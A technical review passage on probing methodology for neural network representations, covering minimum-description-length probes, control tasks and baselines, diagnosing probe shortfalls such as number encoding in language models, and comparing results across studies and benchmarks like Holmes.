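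Usable information depends on both the representation and the probe family. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can have high total information about a property but low usable information if it encodes the property in a highly nonlinear form. Researchers should therefore choose the family to suit their claim. If they want to build a low-compute linear monitor, the relevant quantity is the information that linear probes can use. If they want to claim that the network has no access to a property, linear probes are a poor stand-in for the network's later layers, which can perform nonlinear computations.

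### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort it takes to reach a score. They imagine that Alice knows the representations and labels, Bob knows only the representations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe predicts the labels well, Alice needs to send little more than corrections to its predictions, but Bob must have the same probe.

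In their online code, both train the probe as they go. Alice sends the first small block of labels without a probe. They each train a probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They then retrain on both blocks and continue. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1),

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and p_i is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the next one. Voita and Titov end the blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of the data. A probe that needs many examples compresses the early blocks badly, which makes the code longer even if the final accuracy is high.

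Their other method, the variational code, adds the number of bits needed to describe the probe's weights to the number needed for the labels. Training minimizes this total and removes hidden units that take more bits to describe than they save on the labels. The table compares real parts of speech with a control task, using ELMo's input layer and a probe that starts with two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

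| ELMo's input layer | Real labels | Control labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of an ordinary probe, % | 93.7 | 96.3 |
| Online code, thousands of bits | 173 | 302 |
| Variational code, thousands of bits | 163 | 267 |
| Hidden units left in the two layers | 33 and 49 | 214 and 137 |

At the input layer, the probe is more accurate on the random control labels than on the real ones, but the code for the control labels is 64% to 75% longer. The layer contains nearly all the information needed for the control labels, but the probe has to memorize them word by word. Although the layer lacks some of the information needed for the real labels, the rest is easy to learn. Across ten probe settings, the probe was more accurate on the control task in eight, while the real labels always had the shorter code.

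Description length also separates trained and untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. In a second experiment on part of speech, the probe's accuracy was 97.8% on ELMo's first layer above the input and 95.7% with random weights in that layer. The online code was 192,000 bits long for the trained layer and 294,000 bits for the random one.

But a code can be long because the representation lacks information or because the information is hard to learn. Voita and Titov partly separate these causes by taking the length of the online code and subtracting the loss of a probe trained on all the data. The difference measures how hard the information is to learn. The probe's loss can still come from missing information, the probe's own limits, or both.

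### An autoencoder that scores badly on word content

In one of Conneau and colleagues' tasks, the probe has to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contains. One of their encoders is an autoencoder, trained to turn a sentence into a vector from which a second network, the decoder, can reproduce the sentence. This training should have required the encoder to keep the words, yet it seems to fail at the task.

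| Representation | Word content, accuracy in % |
|---|---|
| Word counts | 97.8 |
| Averaged fastText vectors | 91.6 |
| BiLSTM-max, random weights | 88.8 |
| BiLSTM-max, trained on natural language inference | 87.3 |
| BiLSTM-max, trained on English–French translation | 58.3 |
| BiLSTM-max, trained as an autoencoder | 17.5 |

Conneau and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder stores the words in a complex way that their multilayer perceptron can't easily read. But the scores for this task come from a linear classifier, because it consistently did better than the perceptron, which had at most 200 hidden units to separate 1,000 words.

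The decoder needs the words, but this shows that they are in the vector, and that the whole shortfall is a problem of extraction, only if the decoder succeeds. If it reproduced the right word in 90% of the probing sentences, anyone could find the word in its output, and the vector would support an accuracy of at least 90%. However, Conneau and colleagues report no reconstruction score for the autoencoder, although they give test scores for the translation, parsing and inference encoders. They also trained it on proceedings of the European Parliament and probed it with sentences from books, so it may reproduce some of the 1,000 words badly even if it copies parliamentary speeches well.

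Reconstruction can be far from perfect. Adi and colleagues trained autoencoders on Wikipedia sentences and measured reconstruction by BLEU, which compares short sequences of words in the output with those in the original and gives an exact copy 100. Their largest autoencoder, with vectors of 1,000 numbers, scored 32.5. Its BLEU was higher than that of the version with 750 numbers, but a probe recovered word content less accurately. Adi and colleagues suspect that the larger decoder had become better at guessing likely words without help from the vector. When they shuffled the words in each sentence, BLEU fell to 8.2 while the probes did about as well as before, which supports the idea that much of the reconstruction depended on the decoder's knowledge of English. (Their probe only had to decide whether a given word occurred in the sentence, so its accuracy isn't comparable with the 17.5%.)

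The 17.5% accuracy is weak evidence of how much information the autoencoder's vector contains. Fano's inequality converts an error rate into a minimum amount of information. If the 1,000 words are equally common, identifying one takes about 10 bits. An accuracy of 17.5% implies that the vector contains at least 1.1 of those bits, and 88.8% implies at least 8.3. These are only minimums, so the autoencoder's vector could still contain all 10 bits.

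The encoder with random weights has the same design as the trained one, so lack of room in the vector can't explain the shortfall. A vector of this kind can hold the word in a form that a linear classifier can use. Training must have either removed the information or made it harder to read. This doesn't apply to the gated convolutional network, which already scored only 17.1% before training and scored 16.8% as an autoencoder.

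A researcher could settle much of this by running Conneau and colleagues' decoder on the vectors of the probing sentences and counting how often the right word appears in its output. These words are in the middle of the frequency range and usually hard to guess, so a high count would show that the vector contains them. A low count would be ambiguous because the decoder was trained on parliamentary text. In that case, the researcher could freeze the encoder and train a new decoder on sentences from books.

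### Tests that separate the causes

The table lists five ways to investigate a shortfall, what it would mean if the gap shrank, and what would remain possible if it didn't.

| Test | If the gap shrinks | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Train the probe on more labels | Training error caused part of it | The type of probe, the representation or the labels limit the score |
| Use a larger or different probe | The first probe missed information that was there | The information is absent, or neither probe can read it |
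| Use other layers, tokens or ways of pooling | The network has the information somewhere else | The places tested may all lack it, or all store it in a form the probe can't read |
| Correct the labels in a test sample | Wrong labels caused part of it | Wrong test labels are not the main cause |
| Compare with a matched skyline | The first skyline had a better classifier or more labels | This probe can read the property better from a network trained for it |

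The first test is to plot a learning curve, which shows the probe's loss at several training sizes. Suppose the loss is 0.60 bits with 10,000 labels, 0.50 with 20,000 and 0.45 with 40,000. If each doubling continues to bring half the previous improvement, the loss will approach 0.40. If the skyline loss is 0.20, more labels would close only 0.05 bits of the remaining 0.25-bit gap. Such forecasts are rough, since a probe may need a minimum number of examples to learn a pattern at all. Zhang and Bowman's experiments with untrained networks show how much the amount of labelled data can matter.

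Larger probes give less clear results. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) studied image networks meant to forget part of their training data. After two of the methods tested, a probe with a hidden layer scored about 3 percentage points higher than a linear probe (86.7% against 83.3%, and 93.5% against 90.2%). After a third method, it scored 1 point lower (87.1% against 88.1%). A hidden layer of that size can usually come close to imitating a linear probe, so the lower score probably reflects a problem in training the probe. A larger probe's failure to do better is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing, unless the researcher checks that the probe had enough data.

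*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes for contradiction had an error rate of 86.1% in the late layers of a language model, and that a probe with 128 hidden units had an error rate of 83.4%. The paper treats the second result as evidence against the idea that the information had only moved into a nonlinear form. But it leaves other explanations open, including that irrelevant activity obscures the signal or that the signal is spread over many directions. Error rates this high also need to be compared with chance, because if there were only two labels, reversing the answers of a probe that was wrong 86% of the time would make it right 86% of the time.

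Where the probe reads the network can matter more than its size. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to predict the final answer that the language model DeepSeek-R1 would give to multiple-choice questions. A linear probe reached 31.85% accuracy, a little above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, reached 87.98%. The paper also reports 28.24% for an attention probe trained on random labels and concludes that its probes read out information and don't perform extra computation. That control can't support this conclusion, for the reasons given earlier about labels shuffled example by example. But the attention probe's 87.98% shows that the linear probe's result was a poor guide to what the model's states contain.

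Averaging over tokens can also hide a signal. Suppose one token in a text of L tokens carries a signal of strength θ, and every token has independent noise of size σ. The average has a signal of θ/L and noise of σ/√L, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls from θ/σ to θ/(σ√L). With 100 tokens, it is ten times lower. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) proves that linear classifiers on averaged inputs need a strong signal to overcome this problem.

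Reading only the last token has the opposite weakness. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained probes to detect corrupted prompts. At the first layer of Qwen2.5-3B, a probe on the last token was near chance, while a probe on the average over the prompt had an AUROC of about 0.91. The layer contained the information, but the probe could not yet read it from the last token's vector. At the best layer, the AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.991 for the last token and 0.986 for the average.

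Pooling doesn't always make a difference. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that averaging changed the AUROC for sentiment by only 0.006 to 0.015 in three models, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Taking the highest score of any token was worse than using the last token in every case. But the probe's direction was fitted on last tokens, so this result shows only that the direction doesn't transfer to scoring every token.

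Some shortfalls come from plain mistakes. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), a probe on averaged vectors first scored near chance. The probe compared two numbers in the thousands that differed by about 1, but the evaluation used a number format that could only represent values 8 to 16 apart at that size, so rounding removed the difference. The researchers found the problem and repeated the evaluation in a more precise format. Testing a probe on an easy property that it should certainly find would catch many such mistakes.

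To check the labels, a researcher can have experts relabel a random sample of test items without seeing the original labels or the probe's answers. Relabelling only the items the probe got "wrong" takes less work, but it biases the result because it can raise the probe's score and never lower it. It misses any items where the probe's answer matches a mistaken label. A sample of a couple of hundred items leaves a margin of error of several points, so a more precise estimate needs a larger sample.

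Even all five tests may not distinguish the causes. If the gap remains with more labels, larger probes, other layers and corrected labels, and the matched skyline scores well, then the representation is worse for these probes than one trained for the property. But the information could be missing, or it could be present in a form that none of the probes can decode, as in an encrypted message. No finite set of failed probes can rule out the second possibility, so proving that the information is missing requires an argument about how the network computes its vectors, like the one about averaged word vectors and word order.

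### Numbers that linear probes could not recover

A recent series of papers about numbers shows how a different kind of probe can overturn a negative result. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave three language models addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits and trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of each number from the models' internal states. The predictions correlated very highly with the true values, but at every layer fewer than half were within 1% of the right number. Zhu and colleagues suggested that the models either used a stronger nonlinear code or represented numbers imprecisely. They then tried a probe with 256 hidden units, which had no clear advantage over the linear probes.

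A researcher who relied on the larger probe alone might have settled on imprecision. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, instead used earlier findings that the vectors for numbers follow wave-like patterns. They studied models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, in which every whole number from 0 to 999 is a single token with its own input vector x. Their probe gives the 1,000 numbers the scores

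(W_out S)ᵀ (W_in x).

W_in reduces the vector to 100 values. S is a fixed table that represents each number with sines and cosines of different frequencies, and W_out maps each of these representations to 100 values as well. The number whose representation best matches the vector gets the highest score. A wave that repeats every ten numbers, for example, separates 437 from 438 as clearly as 7 from 8. A probe that predicts size along a single direction must instead distinguish two very close values.

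The probe recovered numbers with near-perfect accuracy in almost all the models, and it consistently beat the earlier kind of linear probe on the same vectors. Kadlčík and colleagues tested the probe only on numbers left out of training, so memorization can't explain this result. Its accuracy was 0 on random vectors and also when they shuffled the vectors among the numbers.

Each of the new probe's scores is still a weighted sum of the numbers in x, so an ordinary linear classifier with 1,000 labels could represent the same solution. But that classifier couldn't learn the weights for a number it had never seen, since each model has only one input vector per number. The new probe's fixed waves supply the missing information. This reduces what was called training error above, which is why adding hidden units was the wrong remedy.

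The two studies differ in more than the probe, since Zhu and colleagues also used different models, much longer numbers, and internal states instead of input vectors. But *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method to internal layers and ordinary text, and its wave-based probes exceeded 90% accuracy in most tests. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) also found that linear probes did poorly on sums of three-digit numbers, while other probes accurately recovered the model's answer from deeper layers.

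Štefánik and colleagues also found that probes trained on artificial arithmetic problems did poorly on natural text, while probes trained on natural text worked on both. For numbers that take up several tokens, they tried to recover the earlier tokens from the vector of the last one. TunedLens, a general-purpose tool that translates internal states into the words the model would predict, recovered the second-to-last token about 50% of the time, while a wave-based probe recovered it 99% of the time. The wave-based probe's accuracy was close to zero for tokens five positions back, and that shortfall has the same range of possible causes as the first one.

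OLMo 2 32B remains an exception. The wave-based probe did poorly on this model, whose number vectors show little of the wave pattern. Yet the model gets only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. It has to identify the numbers from those same input vectors, so they must contain the information, and the probe must have failed to extract it. Štefánik and colleagues left out models above 30 billion parameters, so how OLMo 2 32B encodes numbers is still unknown.

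## Comparing results across studies that use different controls

The tests that distinguish between possible causes of a shortfall require access to the network, the probe and the labelled data. A researcher comparing a new result with a published one often has only the paper, so the comparison depends on what the paper includes.

### What a later researcher needs

A fair comparison requires the same labels, training and test split, type of probe, number of labelled examples, metric and reference scores. If any of these differ, or a paper doesn't report them, two scores can differ for reasons unrelated to the networks.

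The way a study splits its data into training and test sets can alone decide the result. Cao and colleagues describe an earlier study that probed BERT for hypernymy, the relation between "robin" and "bird". Accuracy was above 0.90 when only the more general word in each test pair was new to the probe, but below 0.60, close to chance, when both words were new. A paper that gave the first figure without explaining the split would seem to show that BERT encodes hypernymy well.

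Probe accuracy in Bollepally and colleagues' study depended on both the amount of training data and the type of probe. Their linear probe for ten emotions scored 63.6% with 320 training descriptions per emotion and 58.7% with 80. If a probe on another network scored 60% with 80 descriptions per emotion, it would look 3.6 points worse than the published 63.6%, but it would be 1.3 points better at the same data size. The linear probe also beat a TF-IDF text classifier by 9.0 points, while a simpler probe on the same layer, which picks the emotion with the nearest average vector, scored 52.1%, or 2.5 points below the TF-IDF classifier.

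Reference points with the same name can also differ. Huq and colleagues compared their probes with prompting, which means asking the language model directly. For gpt-oss-20b, the probe's accuracy of 0.82 is 9 points above the average for four prompts but equal to that of the best prompt. A later paper that reports a gain "over prompting" could mean a gain over the average or over the best prompt.

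*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) makes a well-matched comparison between linear probes trained on a representation shared by several language models and probes trained on each model's own internal states. Both sets of probes use balanced classes and the same settings, which the paper lists down to the random seed. The two sets perform almost equally well on two-label tasks, and differences in settings or class balance cannot explain that result.

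### Two papers on the same property

Suppose two papers probe different networks for the 45 parts of speech in the Penn Treebank. Paper A reports a gain of 76 points over the majority baseline, and paper B reports a selectivity of 26 points. The table gives all the scores, with the two published ones in bold.

| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline, % | 14 | 14 |
| Accuracy on the real task, % | 90 | 97 |
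| Gain over the majority, points | **76** | 83 |
| Accuracy on the control task, % | 50 | 71 |
| Selectivity, points | 40 | **26** |

A reader can work out paper A's accuracy by counting the labels in the treebank, since 14 + 76 = 90. Paper B's accuracy is much harder to recover because its control accuracy could be anything from about 14%, if the probe memorized nothing, to 74%. Its accuracy on the real task could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

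If paper B also published its control accuracy of 71%, readers would learn that its probe is 7 points more accurate than paper A's, but not which probe is more selective. Paper A doesn't include enough information to tell how well its probe would do on random labels, so someone would have to obtain the network, rebuild the probe and train it on a control task. In this example, the result would reverse the ranking, because paper A's probe is more selective.

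Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things. Paper B's network is better for tagging words, but that may be just because it makes words easier to identify, as the first layer of ELMo seems to do compared with the second. Accuracy on words that have more than one tag in the training data would help settle this, but neither paper reports it.

### The Holmes review and benchmark

Often there is no second result to compare with. In *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) searched about 28,000 papers from 2015 to August 2023 and found 274 that probe language models for linguistic properties. These studies cover 289 tasks and 161 models but overlap very little. Only three models had results for more than 20% of the tasks, and part of speech was the only task with results for more than 20% of the models (23%). BERT was the most widely probed model, with results on 72% of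 the tasks.

The review analyses the studies' citations, aims, methods and coverage, but not which baselines or controls they used, so it can't show how common each control is. It does show that the evidence about controls comes from a narrow range of cases. Only 12.5% of the studies deal mainly with probing methods, and together they used 24 models and 36 tasks.

Waldis and colleagues built a benchmark that applies the same procedure to 208 English datasets covering word forms, syntax, meaning, reasoning and the structure of longer texts.

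1. They take vectors from the model's last layer and average them if the property belongs to a phrase or sentence.
2. They train a linear probe, using 70% of the data for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing unless the dataset has its own split.
3. They repeat this with five random seeds and report macro-F1, or a correlation if the property is a number.
4. They compute selectivity as the difference in F1 between the real labels and random ones.
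5. They compute compression, which is the length of a code that treats all labels as equally likely, divided by the description length with the probe. A compression of 2 means that the probe halves the number of bits.

The standard deviation across seeds averaged only 0.02. Average selectivity was 0.31 and average compression was 1.9. Datasets with higher task scores tended to have higher selectivity and compression, with rank correlations of about 0.65. Waldis and colleagues consider these results strong evidence that the task score is reliable, and they use that score as their main measure.

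The correlation with selectivity is weaker evidence than it seems. Waldis and colleagues describe the control labels as randomly assigned, but don't say that each word type always gets the same label. If the labels vary from example to example, selectivity is the task score minus chance, so it will almost inevitably rise with the task score. They also measured selectivity only for models with 10 million to 200 million parameters, to save computation. Larger models usually have longer vectors, which give a linear probe more weights to memorize with.

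The benchmark is mainly useful for comparing models directly. Among 59 models, none was best at everything, and larger models generally did better. The probes did better on word forms and syntax than on the other types of property. Waldis and colleagues also compared small encoders, which read text in both directions, with small decoders, which read only from left to right. The encoders won 52% of their comparisons with other models and the decoders 21%.

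Waldis and colleagues attribute this gap to the decoders' lack of access to later words. That is plausible, particularly for properties of single words, but the choice of layer might also contribute. In Bollepally and colleagues' study of a decoder, accuracy peaked at layer 11 of 28 and declined towards the end. A benchmark that uses only the last layer may put some models at a disadvantage, even though it treats all models alike.

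### References in eleven papers from 2026

The table below illustrates how much recent papers differ in their controls. It is not a systematic count, and it gives examples from each paper rather than listing every control. Two of the papers were not discussed earlier in this report. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) intervenes on a language model's internal state and uses a probe to identify which of nine sentences was injected. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a model will produce a certain marker in its output.

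| Paper | Reference for the probe's score | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* | The model's own answer | Whether the model can report what the probe finds |
| *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* | Chance, with confidence intervals | Guessing |
| *Excess Separability* | Random labels; best classifier on surface differences | Errors in the evaluation; superficial cues |
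| *One Adapter Pair per Model* | Probes on each model's own states | Loss from using a shared representation |
| Heidari and colleagues | Random directions | Whether most directions work as well |
| Bollepally and colleagues | Chance; shuffled labels; TF-IDF; input embeddings | Guessing; information in the separate words |
| Bei and colleagues | Random vectors | Label frequencies |
| Cao and colleagues | Random vectors, with their score subtracted | Label frequencies |
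| Huq and colleagues | Shuffled labels; TF-IDF; prompting | Errors in the evaluation; wording; what the model can report |
| Kazei | Majority baseline; four text baselines | Label frequencies; wording |
| Schumacher and colleagues | Majority baseline; random weights; best dedicated system | Label frequencies; effect of training; attainable score |

Seven of the eleven rows include a random element, which may be the labels, the vectors, a direction or the network's weights. Readers can't compare results from two abstracts that describe them only as "above the random baseline", because the baselines may differ.

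Even the two papers that use random vectors are hard to compare. Only Cao and colleagues keep the test words out of training, and they report F1, while Bei and colleagues emphasize accuracy. The amount of labelled data also varies widely across the table. Heidari and colleagues computed their direction from 16 pairs of prompts, whereas Huq and colleagues trained on about 5,000 examples.

### How stable rankings are

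Differences in controls matter less when researchers only want to rank representations and every reasonable method gives the same ranking. Belinkov notes that a few studies found similar rankings with simple and complex probes, but calls this evidence somewhat anecdotal.

In *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) tested whether the choice of classifier and training size changes how encoders compare. They scored seven sentence encoders on nine English tasks, using four types of classifier and six training sizes from 2,000 to 100,000 examples. For each pair of settings, they correlated the seven encoders' scores on each task and averaged the correlations over the tasks. A value of 1 means the two settings gave the encoders the same relative scores. The table shows the lowest and average values across training sizes. Logistic regression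 is a linear probe, and a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees.

| Classifiers compared | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression and multilayer perceptron | .48 | .79 |
| Logistic regression and random forest | .41 | .64 |
| Multilayer perceptron and random forest | .49 | .63 |
| Naive Bayes and random forest | .03 | .32 |
| Naive Bayes and multilayer perceptron | −.04 | .24 |
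| Naive Bayes and logistic regression | −.06 | .20 |

The two most common types of probe agree fairly well. They probably agree better than the table suggests, because Eger and colleagues counted a correlation as zero if its p-value was above 0.2. With seven encoders, that sets every correlation weaker than about 0.55 to zero. The negative values also had to pass this threshold, so on some tasks two classifiers put the encoders in roughly opposite order. However, all the severe disagreements involve naive Bayes, which few researchers would use to probe a neural network.

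Changing only the amount of data had less effect. The average correlation between training sizes was .67 for naive Bayes and between .81 and .85 for the other three classifiers. Eger and colleagues found that results were least stable with 2,000 and 100,000 examples, and they recommend a linear probe with about 10,000. But 2,000 and 100,000 were the smallest and largest sizes tested, so results at those sizes would be expected to agree least with the others. The lower stability is not evidence that 100,000 examples give worse results. Eger and colleagues also warn against mistaking their "region of stability" for a "region of truth".

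The researchers then used the recommended setting to compare English with Turkish, Russian and Georgian. For most encoders, tasks that were relatively easy in English were not reliably so in the other languages. The researchers suggest that results carry over better between similar languages. Differences in the datasets may also have contributed. The Turkish data for subject number have five examples of one label for every example of the other, so always guessing the more common label is right 83% of the time, compared with 50% in English. The task of identifying a word in the sentence had 1,000 possible answers in the original English version and 30 in the other languages.

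In an earlier study that Eger and colleagues discuss, Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska found that results for English and Polish mostly agreed. They took both datasets from the same collection of translated texts and made them the same size. The two studies differ in languages as well as methods, so this isn't a clean test, but the result is what one would expect if unmatched data caused some of the disagreement.

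The Holmes benchmark provides the best evidence that model rankings are stable. Waldis and colleagues made a smaller version, FlashHolmes, that uses 1/32 of the training examples. With 95% probability, a model's overall rank in the two versions differs by no more than about 1.5 places. This stability comes partly from averaging over many datasets and including models of very different sizes, so the order of two similar models on one task may not be reliable. The comparison also tests only a change in the amount of data, since both versions use the same probe.

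Rankings are most likely to change when the reference changes, and they can reverse without a new probe or more data. For example, ELMo's first layer is more accurate than its second on part-of-speech tagging but less selective, and French moved from first to last among four languages once baselines and skylines were taken into account.

The lack of shared controls makes it harder to combine results across studies, but it affects some comparisons more than others. A large difference in average accuracy between two networks will probably remain if researchers switch from one common probe to another, while a small difference may not. Researchers can't compare the sizes of two gains measured from different reference points.

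Requiring everyone to use the same control would not solve this, because studies address different questions. *Excess Separability* examines a difference between two sets of test items, which it says requires the best classifier that can be built from surface differences, in addition to random labels. A study of what training contributes needs an untrained network as a control, but that control would be of little use to someone choosing a deception detector. Belinkov also doesn't expect every study to run every control.

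### Proposals for common practice and their costs

Belinkov recommends setting a lower and an upper bound for every result, and adding control tasks for properties of words or control datasets for properties of sentences. These take very different amounts of work. A majority baseline takes seconds to compute, while a control task requires training a second probe on vectors the researcher already has. Setting an upper bound can take as little as having a linguist check 200 labels or as much as training a dedicated network. Control datasets require retraining the network under study, which most people who work with large language models cannot do.

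Belinkov also describes a proposal to report accuracy and complexity for a range of probes instead of choosing one. This would make it easier to compare studies by researchers who prefer different probes, provided they test overlapping ranges and measure complexity the same way. The proposal requires training perhaps dozens of probes for each representation.

Barez and colleagues list six standards for probing studies:

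- report a control task
- use the simplest adequate probe
- test whether the network uses the information
- show results for all layers
- distinguish encoding from use
- repeat the experiment with different seeds and data splits

Probing all 32 layers of a network with five seeds, on both the real task and one control task, requires 320 probes instead of one. That is practical for linear probes because the network has to process the text only once. Testing whether the network uses the information takes more compute, because it requires changing the internal states and running the network again.

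Two studies could follow all six of these standards and still not be comparable. The standards do not include a majority baseline, text baseline or skyline, although Barez and colleagues separately recommend a probe on random representations. Barez and colleagues' definition of a control task also allows random labels for individual examples, so two papers could both follow the standard and report selectivities with different meanings.

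A shared benchmark such as Holmes goes further because it fixes the data, the probe and the controls. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the full version of Holmes takes about six days of GPU time to compute the vectors and two more to train the probes. FlashHolmes needs about 3% of the computation, or roughly six hours, but leaves out 18 datasets that require a licence. Both versions are limited to English and the last layer, and neither selectivity nor compression measures what training contributed or how close a score is to the attainable maximum. However, researchers can use the same procedure to score simpler representations, such as word counts and context-free word vectors.

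The benchmark's headline ranking is based on the share of comparisons that a model wins, so adding weak models raises the other models' scores, and a narrow win counts as much as a large one. Researchers who want to reuse a result need the F1 scores for each dataset.

More recent benchmarks mostly standardize tests of the causal and behavioural properties of representations. Barez and colleagues name RAVEL, MIB and AxBench as examples, the last two from 2025. Researchers have used such tests to compare methods for finding meaningful directions in a network. The tests help establish whether a direction affects what a model does, which a probe's score cannot show, but they don't replace reference scores for probing.

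The easiest improvement would be for researchers to publish their data split and the probe's prediction for every test item. Others could then calculate any metric that needs only predicted labels, as well as the majority baseline, the per-word majority baseline and the score of a text classifier. In the example of papers A and B, they could also compare accuracy on ambiguous words. AUROC would also require the predicted probabilities, and description length would require both those and the predictions made during training.

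Published predictions can't replace control tasks, untrained-network baselines or conditional probing, all of which require access to the network or its vectors. Researchers may lose that access if a company withdraws a model or nobody keeps the weights. Those with time for only a few comparisons have good reason to run these comparisons first and leave text baselines to others, as long as the labelled text is public.
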